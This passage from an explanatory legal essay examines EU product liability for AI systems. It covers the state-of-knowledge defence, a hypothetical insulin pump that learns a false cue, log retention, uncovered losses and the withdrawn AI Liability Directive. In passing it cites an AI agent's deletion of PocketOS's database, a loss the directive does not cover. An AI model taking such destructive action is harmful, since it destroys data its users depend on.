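A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company itself knew, so a small company is not excused because it had not read the research. This standard resembles Zhou and colleagues' test of whether any "available and conceivable" method could have predicted the harm, except that a merely conceivable method would not count.

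If a manufacturer still controls a product after sale, the relevant knowledge includes what scientists learn during that time. A fault that nobody could have found at launch may be easy to find two years later. The article joins the time of sale and the period of control with "or", so courts may have to decide which one matters when they lead to different answers.

As with the galloping robot dog, whether unpredictable behaviour can qualify depends on how broadly a court describes what went wrong. A manufacturer could say that nobody could have discovered the particular false connection its device learned. The victim could reply that the device was able to act on false connections without a limit, and that researchers have known about this problem for years.

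An English case under the 1985 directive supports the victim. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not tell which bags were infected. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. Courts in the EU need not follow this decision, but the same reasoning would apply to a manufacturer that knows its system will sometimes fail but cannot predict when.

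If courts took this reasoning to its limit, the defence would be useless for AI, because every developer knows that learned systems can behave unexpectedly. Lawmakers kept the defence for all products, so they presumably meant it to have some effect. It could reasonably cover a type of failure that no published research had described and no existing test could reveal. It should not cover a failure that an ordinary test would have exposed, even if no manufacturer had thought to run it.

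Member states may keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, provided they notify the Commission. They may also introduce such rules for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. A claim over the same device could therefore succeed in one country and fail in another.

### A pump that learned the wrong sign

Suppose a company launches a new insulin pump in 2029, when all these rules apply. The pump learns each patient's habits and gives some insulin shortly before meals. One patient in Ireland usually cooks over a hot stove, so her pump learns that warm skin means she is about to eat. Then she has a fever and eats almost nothing, but the pump keeps giving insulin as if she were about to eat. By the time its sensor detects that her blood sugar is falling, she has had too much insulin. She faints and breaks her hip.

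The company tested the pump on 300 patients but excluded anyone who was ill, so nobody had tested it during a fever. Under Irish law she can sue for negligence as well as under the directive, which leaves fault-based claims intact.

| Issue | Negligence | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | The company was careless, and this caused her injury. | The pump was defective, and this caused her injury. |
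| Whether foreseeability matters | Yes. The company must have been able to foresee this kind of harm. | Not for the basic claim. |
| Whether the company can blame later learning | It can argue that it could not have known what the pump would learn. | No, if it still controls the software. |
| What the missing fever test means | She must show that a careful company would have run it. | The company must show that nobody could have discovered the defect. |

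Her negligence claim is reasonably strong. An overdose is the obvious danger of an insulin pump, and fevers are common. But the company can reply that regulators accepted its trial, that other manufacturers also exclude sick patients, and that nobody expected a pump to confuse a fever with cooking.

The claim under the directive is stronger because the public can expect an insulin pump not to give a dangerous overdose to someone with a fever. The company's best defence is that the fault could not have been discovered with the knowledge available at the time, but a simple test with warm skin and no meals would probably have exposed it.

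The log could show whether the pump caused the accident. If it recorded skin temperature, blood sugar and each dose, an expert could see that the pump gave insulin after warm readings when there was no meal. If the log showed normal doses, both claims would probably fail. If the company had built the pump without the logging that the AI Act requires, the court would presume a defect, and the company would have to disprove it.

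Her case is harder if the log has been deleted. She normally has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the law lets the company delete its logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer. A court cannot order the company to disclose records that no longer exist, and the presumption for missing equipment does not clearly apply to a pump that did keep a log. She could still argue that proof had become excessively difficult, but she would need other evidence that a defect was likely. Patients in this position should ask for the log at once, and it would be sensible to require companies to keep logs longer for devices that can injure people.

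Suppose the test records show that an engineer proposed a fever test and a manager refused to pay for it. That would be strong evidence of negligence and would defeat the state-of-knowledge defence. Suppose instead that the company had tested 300 patients with fevers and found no overdoses. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, but a court might well find that the company had taken reasonable care. The same result would not be enough to establish the defence under the directive, because one company's failure to find a defect does not prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

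The court could reduce or refuse compensation because of the patient's own conduct, for example if she had carelessly ignored an update that corrected the fault.

The company would normally report the injury under the rules for medical devices rather than the AI Act. For these devices, Article 73 of the Act limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights (activeMind.legal's *Article 73*).

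### Criticisms and gaps

Companies object to the cost of testing, documentation and monitoring. Lawmakers partly accepted this criticism in the 2026 amendments, which acknowledge that the burden had been "heavier than expected" and let smaller companies use simpler documentation. Under strict liability, a careful manufacturer may also have to pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. Supporters usually reply that a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, which an injured patient cannot do.

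A more serious weakness is the range of losses the directive leaves out. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not pure economic loss, which is money lost without any such damage. The executive stranded by Matthias's lift could not claim for the missed business meeting. Nor could PocketOS claim for its deleted database, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It also excludes privacy violations and discrimination.

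This gap will matter more as people let agents handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. Lawmakers had a reason to restrict claims, since one software fault can cost thousands of people money at once and overwhelm the courts with claims. Victims can still sue under contract or negligence law, but a contract may put the loss on the customer, and a negligence claim again depends on what the company could have foreseen.

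The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have given people suing over fault easier access to evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects therefore has to rely on national rules about evidence, which vary by country.

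The debate has since reopened. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an October 2026 interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing such rules back. A Green member answered the worry about innovation by saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Opponents of a new law can reply that the 2024 directive already covers exploding chargers, and that lawmakers should see how it works first. But lawmakers will not learn from that directive how to compensate people for losses it excludes.

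Another criticism is that Article 12 requires systems to log events but not the reasons for them. The pump's log might show a warm reading followed by a dose without proving that the first caused the second. This matters less for compensation, where the directive's presumptions can fill the gap, than for the rejected job applicant, who needs to know the basis of the decision to dispute it. Article 86 of the Act partly addresses this by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*). But it comes from the deployer, in this case the employer, who may not know why the software gave the applicant a low score.
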